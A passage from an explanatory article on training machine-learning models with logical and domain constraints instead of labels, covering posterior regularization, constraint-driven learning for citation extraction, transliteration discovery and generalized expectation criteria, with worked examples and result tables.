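# Learning from logical and domain constraints in place of labels

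## What it means to train on constraints instead of labels

Learning from constraints means training a machine-learning model on data without labeled correct outputs. In ordinary supervised learning, a person labels each example, recording, for example, that a thrown pillow is 1.2 m above the floor in a given video frame. With a constraint, the person instead writes down a property that all correct outputs share, such as that the heights in any throw form a parabola. This constraint applies to every throw, but unlike a label, it does not determine the height in any single frame. Constraints can come from physics, grammar, a known proportion or the logical relations between answers. The computer scientist Dan Roth calls this kind of signal incidental supervision.

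Constraints are attractive partly because they can save work. Stewart and Ermon (2017), who trained a network with the parabola as a constraint in *Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge*, note that designing a constraint can take a lot of time, but that the work does not grow with the size of the data set as hand labeling does. For some tasks, the labels may not exist at all. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue that reliable answers become harder to obtain as language models reach or pass human expertise in specialized fields.

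Stewart and Ermon write the two kinds of training as two minimization problems. Let x be an input, y its label and f the model, which turns inputs into outputs. Supervised training searches for the f that minimizes

Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where the loss measures how far each output lies from its label. Constraint training minimizes

Σ g(xᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + R(f)

which contains no y. The function g is a penalty for outputs that lack the required property; for the thrown pillow, it grows with the distance between the predicted heights and the closest parabola. R expresses other preferences among models, such as a preference for simpler ones, and supervised training often includes a term like it. The design of the network adds further preferences that neither formula shows.

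Labels are a special case of constraints. *Conditions for Unnecessary Logical Constraints in Kernel Machines* (2019) writes a positive label for an example as the rule "true implies p(x)" and a negative label as "p(x) implies false", where p is the property to predict. A label rules out more than a requirement that outputs form a parabola, because it permits only one output for its example, while infinitely many parabolas are possible.

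### Necessary and sufficient constraints

A constraint is necessary if the right model satisfies it. It is sufficient if no wrong model that training could reach satisfies it. Domain knowledge usually yields necessary constraints, and whether they are also sufficient is a separate matter. Take the rule "A implies B", where A and B are yes-or-no questions about an image, and two models:

- One model looks at the image and answers both questions correctly.
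- The other answers yes to A and yes to B on every image.

Neither ever breaks the rule, so both have a penalty of zero. The second is a degenerate solution, meaning a useless model that satisfies the constraint.

Training easily finds degenerate solutions, which satisfy the constraint without solving the task. Stewart and Ermon tried to train a network to locate a man walking across a video, using the constraint that a walker's velocity is constant over short periods. A network that outputs the same position for every frame satisfies this constraint with a velocity of zero, and without a safeguard their network always converged to that answer. They therefore added a sufficiency term, a loss term that excludes degenerate solutions, in this case by rewarding the network for spreading out its outputs. Because the network could increase this reward without limit, they needed another term to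 keep the outputs between 0 and 10. Neither term contains any information about where the man is.

Degenerate solutions can survive even when most of the data has labels. In *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier of handwritten digits after replacing the labels of all the sixes with the rule that an image is a 6 if it is a 9 when turned upside down. With DL2, an earlier method that converts such rules into penalties, the network satisfied the rule by never recognizing a 9 in a rotated image, even when the original image was a 6. Li and colleagues added variables that track which part of the rule each input satisfies, and their network reached 98.8% accuracy, comparable to training with all the labels.

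The form of the penalty or reward determines which degenerate solution appears. He et al. trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on mathematics with rewards computed from its own confidence. When the reward was the probability of the whole answer, the answers became very short, because each additional word multiplies the probability by a number below one. When the reward was low average uncertainty per word, the model filled its answers with repetition. Rewarding agreement with the majority of the model's own answers degraded it more slowly, but this reward also has a degenerate solution. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen et al. (2026) found that a model trained on science problems improved for a while, then after about 500 steps converged toward a single output that maximized agreement.

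A model can also satisfy a constraint nontrivially and still be wrong. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes trivial satisfaction of a rule from an unintended interpretation of it. For example, a driving system that must stop for red lights and pedestrians will still stop for both if its network classifies pedestrians as red lights. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) points out that such errors can persist even when the rules are complete and correct, the data is noiseless and the training set covers every possible combination of circumstances, because the correct and faulty models make the same predictions in every case. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) lists similar failures for language models trained without labels. Training can cause a model to collapse, make it more confident in its existing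 preferences, or suppress a correct answer because most of the model's attempts were wrong.

Rewarding varied outputs does not rule out an unintended interpretation, because its outputs are already varied. Stewart and Ermon encountered this problem with images of video-game characters in which Mario appears whenever Peach does. After they excluded constant answers, one wrong model still satisfied the constraint. Its output for Mario was correct when Peach was present and always wrong when she was absent. They ruled out this model by changing the network so that each of the two detectors had to base its answer on one small region of the image.

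### Latent variables and a small tagging example

Much of the earlier work on constraints applied probabilistic models to text, and later research kept the terminology of those models. A standard task is part-of-speech tagging, which assigns each word a tag such as noun or verb. In unlabeled text, the model is given the words and must infer the tags, which are called latent variables because they are never observed in training.

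A hidden Markov model (HMM) describes how tags could have generated the words. As Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Hidden Markov Models*, explain, it makes two simplifying assumptions: each tag depends only on the tag before it, and each word depends only on its own tag. The probability of a sentence x together with a tagging y is then a product over positions:

p(x, y) = Π p(yᵢ | yᵢ₋₁) · p(xᵢ | yᵢ)

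Suppose the only tags are noun and verb, and the sentence is "dogs bark". A sentence starts with a noun with probability 0.8 and with a verb with probability 0.2. After a noun, the next tag is a noun with probability 0.4 and a verb with probability 0.6. After a verb, the next tag is a noun with probability 0.8 and a verb with probability 0.2. A noun is "dogs" with probability 0.02 and "bark" with probability 0.01, while a verb is "dogs" with probability 0.01 and "bark" with probability 0.02. The tagging noun–verb has probability 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.000192. Dividing each tagging's probability by the total for all four taggings gives the posterior, which is the model's distribution over the latent variables (here, the tags) given the words.

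| Tagging of "dogs bark" | Probability with the words | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| noun, noun | 0.000064 | 23% |
| noun, verb | 0.000192 | 69% |
| verb, noun | 0.000016 | 6% |
| verb, verb | 0.000008 | 3% |

In practice we don't know the probabilities in this calculation, so the model has to learn them from the text. The usual method is expectation maximization (EM), which starts with a guess and alternates between two steps. The E-step computes posteriors under the current probabilities, as in the table. The M-step re-estimates the probabilities from those posteriors, treating them as fractional counts, so here "bark" counts as 0.71 of a verb and 0.29 of a noun. Each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, where the likelihood is the probability the model gives to the observed words.

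A model with a high likelihood can still produce poor tags. Ganchev, Graça and colleagues (2010) warn in *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models* that the model may use its latent variables to explain common but irrelevant correlations in the text. Nothing in EM requires the second tag to mean "verb" or to match any other linguistic category. A constraint is one way to tie the tags to their intended meaning.

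The other common tagging model, the conditional random field (CRF), scores taggings given the words, which lets it use overlapping clues such as a word's ending, capitalization and neighbors. Because it assigns no probability to the words themselves, it has no likelihood to maximize on unlabeled text. A constraint on its predictions can supply a training signal instead.

### Hard, soft and expectation constraints

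Ganchev and colleagues' running example is the constraint that every sentence should contain at least one verb. There are several ways to impose it on the sentence "dogs bark".

As a hard constraint, the requirement that a sentence contain a verb forbids the tagging noun–noun. The probability of that tagging goes to the other three, and noun–verb rises from 69% to 89%. Longer sentences make the computation awkward, because the model must track at each position whether a verb has already occurred, and an HMM conditions each tag only on the previous one. A soft constraint penalizes taggings without a verb but still allows them.

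An expectation constraint applies to an average. Ganchev and colleagues define a constraint feature, here the number of verbs in the sentence, and require its expected value under the posterior to be at least 1. In the table the expected number of verbs is 0.8, which is too low. Their method replaces the posterior, inside the E-step, with the closest distribution that meets the requirement. It measures closeness by the KL divergence,

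KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) log(q(y) / p(y))

which is zero when the distributions q and p are equal and positive otherwise. For "dogs bark" the closest distribution gives noun–verb 76% and noun–noun 9%, at a divergence of about 0.10 with natural logarithms. The tagging without a verb is now less likely but still possible. The probability of verb–verb, meanwhile, has tripled to 9%, because a tagging with two verbs helps to raise the average. An expectation constraint can thus push some probability toward wrong answers that happen to balance others.

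The average can also be taken over a whole corpus, so some sentences may lack a verb if others make up for it. *Alternating Projections for Learning with Expectation Constraints* (2012) reports that constraints on an entire data set are very helpful when labels are few. An expectation constraint need not be strict. Ganchev and colleagues either let the average miss its bound by a fixed amount or penalize the miss, and they show that for every permitted amount, some penalty leads to the same learned model. If only one distribution satisfies the constraint, their objective becomes ordinary training on labels.

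Neural networks are usually trained with soft constraints because a penalty can be added to the loss. In *Imposing Hard Constraints on Deep Networks*, Márquez-Neila, Salzmann and Fua (2017) found a workable way to impose hard constraints. They expected it to do better than the existing soft methods, but it did not.

### Labels in "label-free" training

Papers that describe a method as unsupervised or label-free often still use labels, and they do so in three different ways.

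Seed labels are used in the training itself. The objective of Ganchev and colleagues includes a term for labeled sentences, though the set of labeled sentences may be empty. The digit classifier trained with unlabeled sixes had labels for the other nine digits. Papers usually disclose their use of seed labels.

Models trained without labels may still depend on them for tuning, which is easy to overlook. Researchers train many versions of a model, score them on labeled validation examples and keep the best, so the labels affect the result even though they are not part of the training objective. Shi, Livescu and Gimpel (2020), in *On the Role of Supervision in Unsupervised Constituency Parsing*, measured this effect on four parsers that had learned from raw text. These parsers recover the phrase structure of sentences, and earlier work had tuned such parsers on up to 1,700 labeled sentences.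 With 15 labeled sentences for tuning, the F1 score of one parser, ON-LSTM, rose from 39.0 to 51.5 out of 100, while the other three gained 2.2 points or less. A supervised parser with 50 labeled sentences for training and 5 for development scored 55.5, more than any of the four reached even with all 1,700. With only 10 sentences for training and 5 for development, it scored 42.1, well below the tuned ON-LSTM, so learning from raw text did help when labels were very scarce.

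*Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) found much the same for weak supervision, in which keyword rules and other heuristics produce cheap, noisy labels. Across eight data sets, every method tested beat the noisy labels when it was tuned with correct validation labels. When tuned with noisy validation labels, the methods barely beat the noisy labels and did no better than with randomly chosen settings. On most of the data sets, training directly on the correct labels worked better once there were more than ten per class. A very small validation set is not always enough for tuning, however, as *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) found that sets of realistic size may be too small to tell competing methods apart.

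The practice continues with language models. Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026), in *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?*, rewarded models for short or confident answers without checking whether they were right. Every method eventually collapsed, so for each run that had improved, they stopped at peak validation accuracy, which they needed correct answers to find. Rahman and colleagues used labels before training. They sampled 16 solutions to each problem, kept the problems that the model solved at least once but not every time, and drew on that pool for their majority-vote experiments.

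The third use of labels is evaluation, which research can hardly avoid. Evaluation does not change the model, but the labels can supply information that training did not. Stewart and Ermon used labels only for evaluation. Their walking-man network gave positions in arbitrary units, so they used the test labels to find the best scale and offset for each trajectory before measuring the correlation. The result shows that the network followed the man's movement, but not whether it could place him in the frame without the labels.

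Whether constraints did the work of labels in a given case therefore depends on the answers to four questions:

1. What was the constraint?
2. Which wrong models also satisfy it?
3. What selected among the models that satisfy it: an extra loss term, the network's design, the starting point, or something else?
4. Which labels did the researchers use, and did they use them as seeds, for tuning or only for evaluation?

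## Extracting citation fields with rules and a few labels: constraint-driven learning

An early case of learning from constraints comes from information extraction, the task of finding specified kinds of information in text. Chang, Ratinov and Roth (2007), in *Guiding Semi-Supervision with Constraint-Driven Learning*, trained an HMM to divide bibliographic citations into fields. The model gives every word and punctuation mark one of 13 labels, such as author, title or date. One of their examples is the citation of a PhD thesis by Lars Ole Andersen, which an HMM trained on 30 labeled citations divided wrongly:

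| Field | Correct text | Text chosen by the HMM |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Lars Ole Andersen | Lars Ole Andersen. Program analysis and |
| Title | Program analysis and specialization for the C programming language | specialization for the |
| Editor | (none) | C |
| Book title | (none) | programming language |
| Technical report | PhD thesis | PhD thesis |
| Institution | DIKU, University of Copenhagen | DIKU, University of Copenhagen, May |
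| Date | May 1994 | 1994 |

In an HMM, the probability of moving from one field to the next does not depend on the punctuation between them. Chang and colleagues added the rule that fields can change only at punctuation marks. With this rule and the same learned probabilities, the highest-scoring labeling was the correct one.

They wrote eleven rules for citations. Some apply to the whole citation. It must start with an author or editor, and each field must be one unbroken stretch of text that appears at most once. Others concern particular words. For example, "pp." belongs to the page field, and a four-digit number starting with 19 or 20 is a date. They wrote a similar list for a second task, dividing Craigslist apartment adverts into 12 fields such as rent and size.

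These rules are far from enough to determine the correct labeling. In the Andersen citation, a model could label everything before "May 1994" as the author, or swap the title and the institution, without breaking any of the eleven rules. There are also correct labelings that break the rules.

### A learned score with penalties

To combine the rules with the HMM, Chang and colleagues choose the labeling y of a text x that maximizes

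λ·F(x, y) − Σₖ ρₖ d(y, Cₖ)

In the first term, F counts the transitions between labels and the pairings of words with labels, and λ contains a learned weight for each. For an HMM the weights are log probabilities, so λ·F is the log of p(x, y). The second term subtracts a penalty for each rule Cₖ. The distance d is the smallest number of labels that must change for the labeling to satisfy the rule, and ρₖ is the penalty per change.

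Suppose four words without punctuation are labeled author, author, date, date. Two labels must change to satisfy the punctuation rule, so the distance is 2. Because exact distances can be hard to compute, the program went through the text from left to right and counted each label that broke a rule given the labels before it, which gives 1 in this example. The penalty per violation for citations was −log 10⁻⁴, equivalent to dividing a labeling's probability by 10,000. For adverts, each violation divided it by 10.

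Counting violations matters when a correct labeling contains one. If each advert received a single fixed penalty for breaking the punctuation rule, then after one unavoidable violation the model could break the rule elsewhere in the same advert with no further penalty.

Later work, including *Structured learning with constrained conditional models* (Chang, Ratinov and Roth, 2012), calls this kind of model a constrained conditional model. It combines a score learned from data with rules that people write. An infinite penalty for breaking a rule makes it a hard constraint. In principle, a more complex HMM could enforce a rule such as "each field appears at most once", but it would need connections between distant labels, and therefore more parameters and more labeled examples, to learn something its designer already knows. Keeping the rules separate also lets a designer add them to a trained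 model without retraining it.

Rules that connect distant words make the best labeling harder to find, because the fast standard algorithm for HMMs cannot handle them. Chang and colleagues used beam search, which labels the text from left to right and keeps only a fixed number of the best partial labelings. It is fast but can discard the beginning of the best labeling.

Integer linear programming can find the best labeling exactly. Researchers had applied it to hard rules since 2004, and it remained in use long enough to have its own guide, *The Integer Linear Programming Inference Cookbook* (2023). The method represents each possible choice by a variable that is 0 or 1. If z(1, author) is 1 when the first word is part of the author field, the rule about how citations start becomes

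z(1, author) + z(1, editor) = 1

and a solver maximizes the score subject to all such equations and inequalities. Very large problems can be intractable.

### Training on the corrected labelings

Rules that repair a model's output can also improve its training data. Constraint-driven learning, or CODL, works as follows:

1. Fit the HMM to the labeled citations, ignoring the rules. Call its weights λ₀.
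2. For each unlabeled citation, use beam search to find the K labelings with the highest scores, including penalties.
3. Fit a new HMM to all these labelings, giving each the same weight and again ignoring the rules.
4. Set λ to γλ₀ + (1 − γ)λ′, where λ′ contains the new weights and γ is 0.1. Return to step 2.

Chang and colleagues ran five rounds. The rules affect training only through the labelings chosen in step 2, so step 3 is the same simple counting used for labeled data. Step 4 keeps the model from drifting too far from what it learned from the labels. Without the rules and the mixing, and with K = 1, the procedure is hard EM, which uses only the single best labeling instead of a full posterior. *Structured Prediction with Indirect Supervision*, Chang's later thesis (2011), treats CODL with hard rules and Ganchev and colleagues' posterior regularization as two settings of one EM algorithm.

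Keeping more than one labeling helps when there are several ways to repair a violation. Chang and colleagues give the example of the output 11101000 under the rule 1\*0\*, which requires all the ones to come before all the zeros. Changing one digit gives either 11111000 or 11100000. With K = 1, the model trains on one of these as if it were certainly right, whereas training on both leaves the fourth and fifth digits undecided and the other six clear. The experiments used K = 50, but the benefit was small. With 20 labeled citations and no rules at test time, accuracy was 79.4%, slightly below the 79.6% for K = 1. The version in Chang's thesis keeps only the best labeling.

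### Gains in training and at test time

The citation experiments used 1,000 unlabeled citations and between 5 and 300 labeled ones. Chang and colleagues measured the percentage of words and punctuation marks labeled correctly in 100 test citations, and averaged the results over five runs with different labeled sets. They tested every model with and without the rules. In the table, weighted self-training means hard EM with the mixing in step 4, and CODL uses K = 50.

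| Training method | 5 labels, no rules at test | 5 labels, rules at test | 20 labels, no rules at test | 20 labels, rules at test | 300 labels, no rules at test | 300 labels, rules at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 55.1 | 66.6 | 70.1 | 81.1 | 86.1 | 92.5 |
| Hard EM | 60.9 | 69.0 | 72.4 | 82.4 | 80.7 | 89.6 |
| Weighted self-training | 63.6 | 72.5 | 75.0 | 84.0 | 87.1 | 93.4 |
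| CODL | 71.0 | 77.8 | 79.4 | 86.1 | 88.2 | 93.5 |

With 20 labeled citations and no rules at test time, weighted self-training raised accuracy from 70.1% to 75.0%, and using the rules in training raised it to 79.4%. The second gain shows that the HMM had learned some of the knowledge in the rules. With 300 labeled citations, using unlabeled data through plain hard EM lowered accuracy from 86.1% to 80.7%, but mixing in the initial model prevented the loss.

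Applying the rules at test time helped more than applying them in training. With 20 labels, adding the rules to weighted self-training only at test time gave 84.0%, compared with 79.4% for adding them only in training and 86.1% for doing both. When the rules were already applied at test time, training with them as well added 5.3 points with 5 labels, 2.1 with 20 and only 0.1 with 300.

With 20 labels and rules at test time, CODL reached 86.1% accuracy, the same as the supervised HMM with 300 labels and no rules. Adding the rules raised that HMM's accuracy to 92.5%, so the other 280 labels were still useful even with the rules.

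Part of the gain from applying the rules at test time comes from patterns that the HMM cannot represent, however many labels it is trained on. In one experiment, Chang trained an HMM on the test citations as well as the usual training set, so it had already seen every correct answer. It still labeled only 95.6% of the test words and punctuation marks correctly, and adding the rules raised this to 99.2%.

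A more flexible model can learn such a rule if it has enough labels. Chang compared the HMM with a semi-CRF, a CRF that scores whole fields and can therefore learn that they end at punctuation marks. With 300 labeled citations, the semi-CRF reached 92.5%, compared with 89.1% for an ordinary CRF. With only five, the semi-CRF reached 50.7% and the ordinary CRF reached 51.4%. Giving the HMM the punctuation rule raised its score from 58.5% to 63.7% with the same five citations.

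When Chang applied the rules one at a time in semi-supervised training with five labeled citations, the punctuation rule raised accuracy the most, from 64.6% to 71.2%. No other rule added more than about 2 points. All the rules together brought accuracy to about 78%.

### Soft rules and the labels behind them

The adverts show why a rule with exceptions should be soft. Most correct labelings change fields only at punctuation or a new line, but some also change fields elsewhere. With 100 labeled adverts, a supervised HMM reached 76.3%. Hard rules raised this to 78.7% and soft rules to 80.6%.

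Chang and colleagues gave every rule in a domain the same penalty, which they tuned on a development set. The thesis instead estimates a separate penalty for each rule from the labeled training examples. If a fraction p of the words and punctuation marks break a rule, the penalty per violation is log((1 − p)/p). A rule broken at one position in a hundred therefore has a penalty of about 4.6, while a rule that the labeled examples never break has an infinite penalty, which makes it a hard constraint.

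In semi-supervised training with five labeled citations, hard rules scored 78.2% and soft rules 77.7%. The difference may be small because so few examples may not include any exceptions to the rules. With 300 labeled citations, soft rules scored 94.3% and hard rules 92.8%.

The labels therefore provided the starting model and helped set the penalties for breaking the rules. The starting model also remained part of every later model through the mixing in step 4. Its weight in the later experiments is unclear, because the thesis gives it as 0.1 in one place and 0.9 in others.

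### Replacing labeled examples with typical words

A year before CODL, Haghighi and Klein trained a model on the same kind of adverts without any labeled adverts in *Prototype-Driven Learning for Sequence Models* (2006). They gave it three typical words, or prototypes, for each field, such as "pets", "smoking" and "dog" for restrictions. The prototypes also tie each latent class to its field.

Requiring the prototypes to take their own labels raised accuracy only from 46.4% to 53.7%, because the requirement did not affect any other word. Haghighi and Klein then linked each word to the prototypes that occur in similar contexts, and accuracy rose to 71.5%. Adding a boundary label, with punctuation marks as its prototypes, raised it to 74.1%. An ordinary semi-supervised model needed labels for about a quarter of the data to do as well.

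The prototypes were useful because of the assumption that words with similar neighbors usually belong to the same field. Without that assumption, the prototype list left the labels of most words undetermined.

Haghighi and Klein derived the list from the development set, and it contains words that would be hard to guess in advance, such as "drama" for roommates and "carlmont" for addresses. Chang and colleagues took most of their word rules for adverts from this list. The rules in both studies may therefore contain some information about the correct fields.

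### Finding transliterations without labeled pairs

In *Unsupervised Constraint Driven Learning For Transliteration Discovery*, Chang, Goldwasser and colleagues (2009) removed the seed labels. A transliteration is a name written in another language in a way that preserves its pronunciation. Given an English name and a list of candidate words in Russian, Hebrew or Chinese (written in Pinyin, its romanized spelling), their system had to find the matching word.

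Their substitute for seed labels was a romanization table, which maps each character of a language to its most common counterpart in English. At the start, a pair of characters in the table has weight 0 and any other pair has weight −1. To compare two words, the system looks for the alignment of their characters with the highest total weight, then divides this total by the length of the candidate. Hard constraints limit the possible alignments:

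- Each character must match exactly one character or a blank.
- Matches must not cross, so the characters keep their order.
- Language-specific rules restrict which sounds can correspond. There were 20 of these for Chinese, 24 for Hebrew and 17 for Russian.

In each round, the system treats the top candidate for every name as a correct match and the other candidates that the constraints permit as incorrect ones. It then trains a classifier on these pairs to get new character weights. The table gives the percentage of names whose top candidate was correct, before training and after 20 rounds.

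| Knowledge used | Chinese | Russian | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanization table only | 0.5 → 0.3 | 1.0 → 1.3 | 1.7 → 0.7 |
| With the general constraints | 67.1 → 82.2 | 74.3 → 86.7 | 45.0 → 76.0 |
| With all constraints | 73.4 → 84.7 | 79.3 → 90.0 | 66.0 → 85.0 |

Training greatly improved the constrained systems but did almost nothing for the system that had only the romanization table. When nearly all the top candidates are wrong, the classifier trains mainly on incorrect examples. The constraints made enough of the initial top candidates correct for training to improve on them.

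The constraints alone do not determine the weights, because many systematically wrong pairings of characters would also keep the order and match each character once. The romanization table favored the right pairings from the start, much as the labeled citations favored the right fields. The table is also a source of supervision, although it contains no examples of matching names and already exists for many languages.

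The results also compared well with systems that used labels. For Hebrew, Chang and colleagues obtained a mean reciprocal rank of 0.899. This is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct candidate, so a perfect score is 1. The supervised system in Goldwasser and Roth's *Transliteration as Constrained Optimization* (2008) had reached 0.894 with 250 labeled examples. For Russian, the unsupervised system found 73% of 727 names among about 50,000 candidate words. An earlier system that started from 20 labeled examples had found 63%, even though it also used information about when words appeared in the news. The 90.0% for Russian in the table comes from an easier test with 300 names and their 300 matches.

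### When rules help and when they bias a model

Later theoretical work examined why rules have different effects in training and at test time. Wang, He and colleagues (2023), in *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints*, consider a classifier and a rule that may have exceptions. Let V be the average probability that the classifier gives to outputs that break the rule, and V\* the frequency with which the correct output breaks it. They measure error by cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct answer. They prove that some penalty at test time reduces this error if and only if

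V > V\*

Suppose correct outputs break a rule 5% of the time. A small enough penalty on violations helps a classifier that gives them 20% of its probability, but any penalty harms one that gives them 3%. If the rule has no exceptions, enforcing it strictly never increases the error. The error falls by the average of −log(1 − v), where v is the probability the classifier gives to violations for a given input.

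A penalty during training instead narrows the set of models that training is likely to choose, which reduces the risk of fitting chance patterns in a small labeled set. But it can also bias the choice toward a less accurate model. This can happen even when the rule has no exceptions, if the most accurate model the design allows breaks the rule more often than another does.

The citation results fit this account, although Wang and colleagues analyze simpler classifiers and a penalty in the loss, not CODL. Training with rules helped most when there were few labels, and it left less for the rules to correct at test time. With 20 labels, adding the rules at test time gained 9.0 points after weighted self-training and 6.7 after CODL. Wang and colleagues also note that constraints used in practice usually supply only side information and need correct labels as well.

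To reduce the work of writing rules, *An Integer Linear Programming Framework for Mining Constraints from Data* (2020) and *Learning Constraints for Structured Prediction Using Rectifier Networks* (2020) present methods that learn the constraints. But a method that learns constraints from correct outputs needs labels first, even though the constraints are meant to replace labels.

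## Classifying text from labeled words: generalized expectation criteria

Suppose a program has to sort unlabeled newsgroup messages into hockey and baseball. A person can still say that messages containing "puck" are probably about hockey. Druck, Mann and McCallum (2008), in *Learning from Labeled Features using Generalized Expectation Criteria*, trained text classifiers on this kind of knowledge together with unlabeled documents. They call a word like "puck" a labeled feature. It resembles one of Haghighi and Klein's prototypes, but it allows exceptions, so a few messages containing "puck" may be about baseball.

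To express this, they set a target for the classifier's average prediction. For a labeled word k, let p̂ₖ be the target distribution over the classes, such as 90% hockey and 10% baseball. Let Cₖ be the number of unlabeled documents that contain the word. The model's average prediction over those documents is

p̃ₖ(y) = (1/Cₖ) Σ p(y | x)

and training minimizes

Σₖ KL(p̂ₖ ‖ p̃ₖ) + Σⱼ θⱼ² / 2σ²

The first sum penalizes the distance between the target and the average prediction for each labeled word. With a target of 90% hockey, an average prediction of 70% adds a penalty of 0.12, and an average of 90% adds none. The second sum penalizes large weights θ, and σ sets its strength. The classifier is logistic regression, which gives every word a weight for each class and computes its prediction by adding up the weights of the words in a document.

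McCallum, Mann and Druck (2007) named this family of methods in *Generalized Expectation Criteria*. A generalized expectation criterion is any term in a training objective that scores the model's expected value of some quantity. They argue that people find expectations easier to state than weights. For example, someone who knows sports can say that at least 70% of documents containing "ice" should be about hockey, without knowing how the classifier works. The quantity can also be grammatical. In *Semi-supervised Learning of Dependency Parsers using Generalized Expectation Criteria*, Druck, Mann and McCallum (2009) trained a parser with as few as 20 expectations, such as "a noun's parent is often a verb".

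### What a 90% target leaves open

Suppose 100 messages contain "puck" and the target is 90% hockey. Ignoring the penalty on weights, a model that predicts hockey with probability 0.9 for every message has zero loss, and so does a model that predicts it with probability 1 for 90 messages and 0 for the other 10. The target does not determine which 10, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose them.

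McCallum and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria usually leave many settings of the weights equally good. Druck, Mann and McCallum (2007), in *Reducing Annotation Effort using Generalized Expectation Criteria*, show that the gradient of the penalty is zero once the average matches the target. The target therefore cannot move a model from one of these settings to another, and the choice among them must depend on something else.

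The words that messages share partly determine the choice. Logistic regression cannot set each prediction separately, because changing a word's weight changes the prediction for every message that contains it. If ten of the "puck" messages also contain "pitching" and "braves", and a person has labeled those two words as baseball, their targets pull the predictions for these ten messages toward baseball. The target for "puck" then pulls the predictions for the remaining "puck" messages closer to 1.

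The penalty on weights also affects the choice by favoring more moderate predictions, since predicting 1 for some messages and 0 for others requires large weights. It spreads weight to unlabeled words too. Suppose every message with "puck" also contains "goal", and let a word's weight be the amount it adds to the log-odds of hockey. A prediction of 0.9 needs a total weight of log 9, or about 2.2. Putting all of it on "puck" gives a sum of squares of 4.8, while putting 1.1 on each word gives 2.4. The penalty is therefore lower when the words share the weight, and a message containing "goal" but not "puck" then has a 75% probability of being about hockey.

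Mann and McCallum (2010), in *Generalized Expectation Criteria for Semi-Supervised Learning with Weakly Labeled Data*, studied label regularization, which trains a classifier to make its average predicted probabilities over all the unlabeled data match the overall proportion of each class. A classifier can meet this target by predicting the same probabilities for every example, which can make it useless. With proportions of 50%, 35% and 15%, training occasionally gave every example exactly those probabilities, so the classifier assigned every example to the largest class.

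Mann and McCallum discouraged this degenerate solution by dividing the classifier's scores by a temperature T before converting them to probabilities. If the scores of two classes differ by 0.5, the odds between them are about 1.6 to 1 without the temperature and 150 to 1 with T = 0.1. Small differences between examples then push the predictions toward 0 or 1, which makes it hard to give every example the same intermediate probabilities. They used T = 0.1 for all tasks with more than two classes and left the scores unchanged for two-class tasks.

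A single set of overall proportions does not link any word to a class, so label regularization also needs some labeled examples. Knowing the proportions for each of many groups of examples provides more information.

### The gradient and its cost

The gradient explains how "goal" acquires a weight in the first place. Let f be a model feature, which has a weight θ, and let g be the constraint feature, which is 1 if a message contains "puck" and its label is hockey. When θ changes, the expected value of g changes at the rate

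Σₓ (E[f·g] − E[f]·E[g])

where the sum covers the unlabeled messages and the expectations use the model's current predictions for each one. Each term is the covariance of f and g. The gradient of the penalty multiplies this sum by a factor that depends on the gap between average and target.

If f is 1 when a message contains "goal" and its label is hockey, the covariance is p(1 − p) for messages containing both "goal" and "puck", where p is the predicted probability of hockey. It is zero for all other messages. With all weights at zero, p is 0.5, so each message with both words contributes 0.25. The pull on "goal" is therefore proportional to the number of messages it shares with "puck". Common words such as "the" are also pulled toward hockey, but the targets for baseball words pull them toward baseball.

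For a document with one label, the covariance takes little computation. In a CRF, a model feature typically concerns two neighboring labels, while the constraint feature may concern a label anywhere in the sequence. Computing the covariance then requires the joint probability of each neighboring pair with each label elsewhere in the sequence.

Ordinary CRF training needs only the probabilities of neighboring pairs of labels, and takes time proportional to ns² for n words and s possible labels. Mann and McCallum's algorithm for the joint probabilities takes time proportional to ns³, so with 44 part-of-speech tags it takes roughly 44 times as long. They considered this too slow for their largest language tasks, where they used a classifier that labels each word independently. *Alternating Projections for Learning with Expectation Constraints* avoids computing the covariance by first finding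 a separate distribution that meets the targets and then fitting the model to it, with comparable accuracy.

### Experiments with labeled words

Druck and colleagues tested their method on document classification without using any labeled documents in training. They compared it with three simpler uses of the same words:

- Voting: each labeled word in a document votes for its class.
- Training on votes: the votes become labels for an ordinary classifier.
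- Labeled words only: the classifier trains on the same kind of targets but can give weight only to the labeled words.

The table gives the F1 score out of 100, averaged over the classes. The last column gives the number of labeled documents that a semi-supervised classifier needed to do about as well.

| Task | Voting | Training on votes | Labeled words only | Generalized expectation | Labeled documents needed |
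|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey | 77.9 | 84.0 | 85.3 | 91.5 | 40 |
| IBM or Mac | 74.0 | 81.7 | 76.2 | 81.7 | 50 |
| Positive or negative film review | 61.6 | 60.8 | 60.7 | 62.3 | 20 |
| University web pages (4 classes) | 51.4 | 51.3 | 59.3 | 61.5 | 20 |
| Autos and aviation, real or simulated (4 classes) | 57.7 | 52.6 | 52.0 | 55.9 | 80 |
| 20 newsgroups | 49.3 | 51.4 | 58.5 | 66.7 | 300 |

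Generalized expectation was best or tied for best on seven of the nine tasks in the full comparison. For baseball and hockey, allowing weight on unlabeled words raised the score from 85.3 to 91.5. Film reviews were harder, partly because only about five of the 50 candidate words passed the test for being informative.

In that test, a topic model, which groups words that occur together, proposed candidate words from unlabeled text. A program with access to every document's correct label then discarded the uninformative words and assigned classes to the rest. The program was meant to simulate a knowledgeable person, but it let label information influence the results through the choice of words.

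### Timing people on words and documents

Druck and colleagues also asked three people to label 100 words and 100 documents for each of three two-class tasks. Participants could skip words that did not indicate a class and documents that seemed ambiguous. They labeled the words first, so any familiarity they gained with the task helped them with the documents. The system also chose the documents its current classifier was least certain about, so that each label would be more useful.

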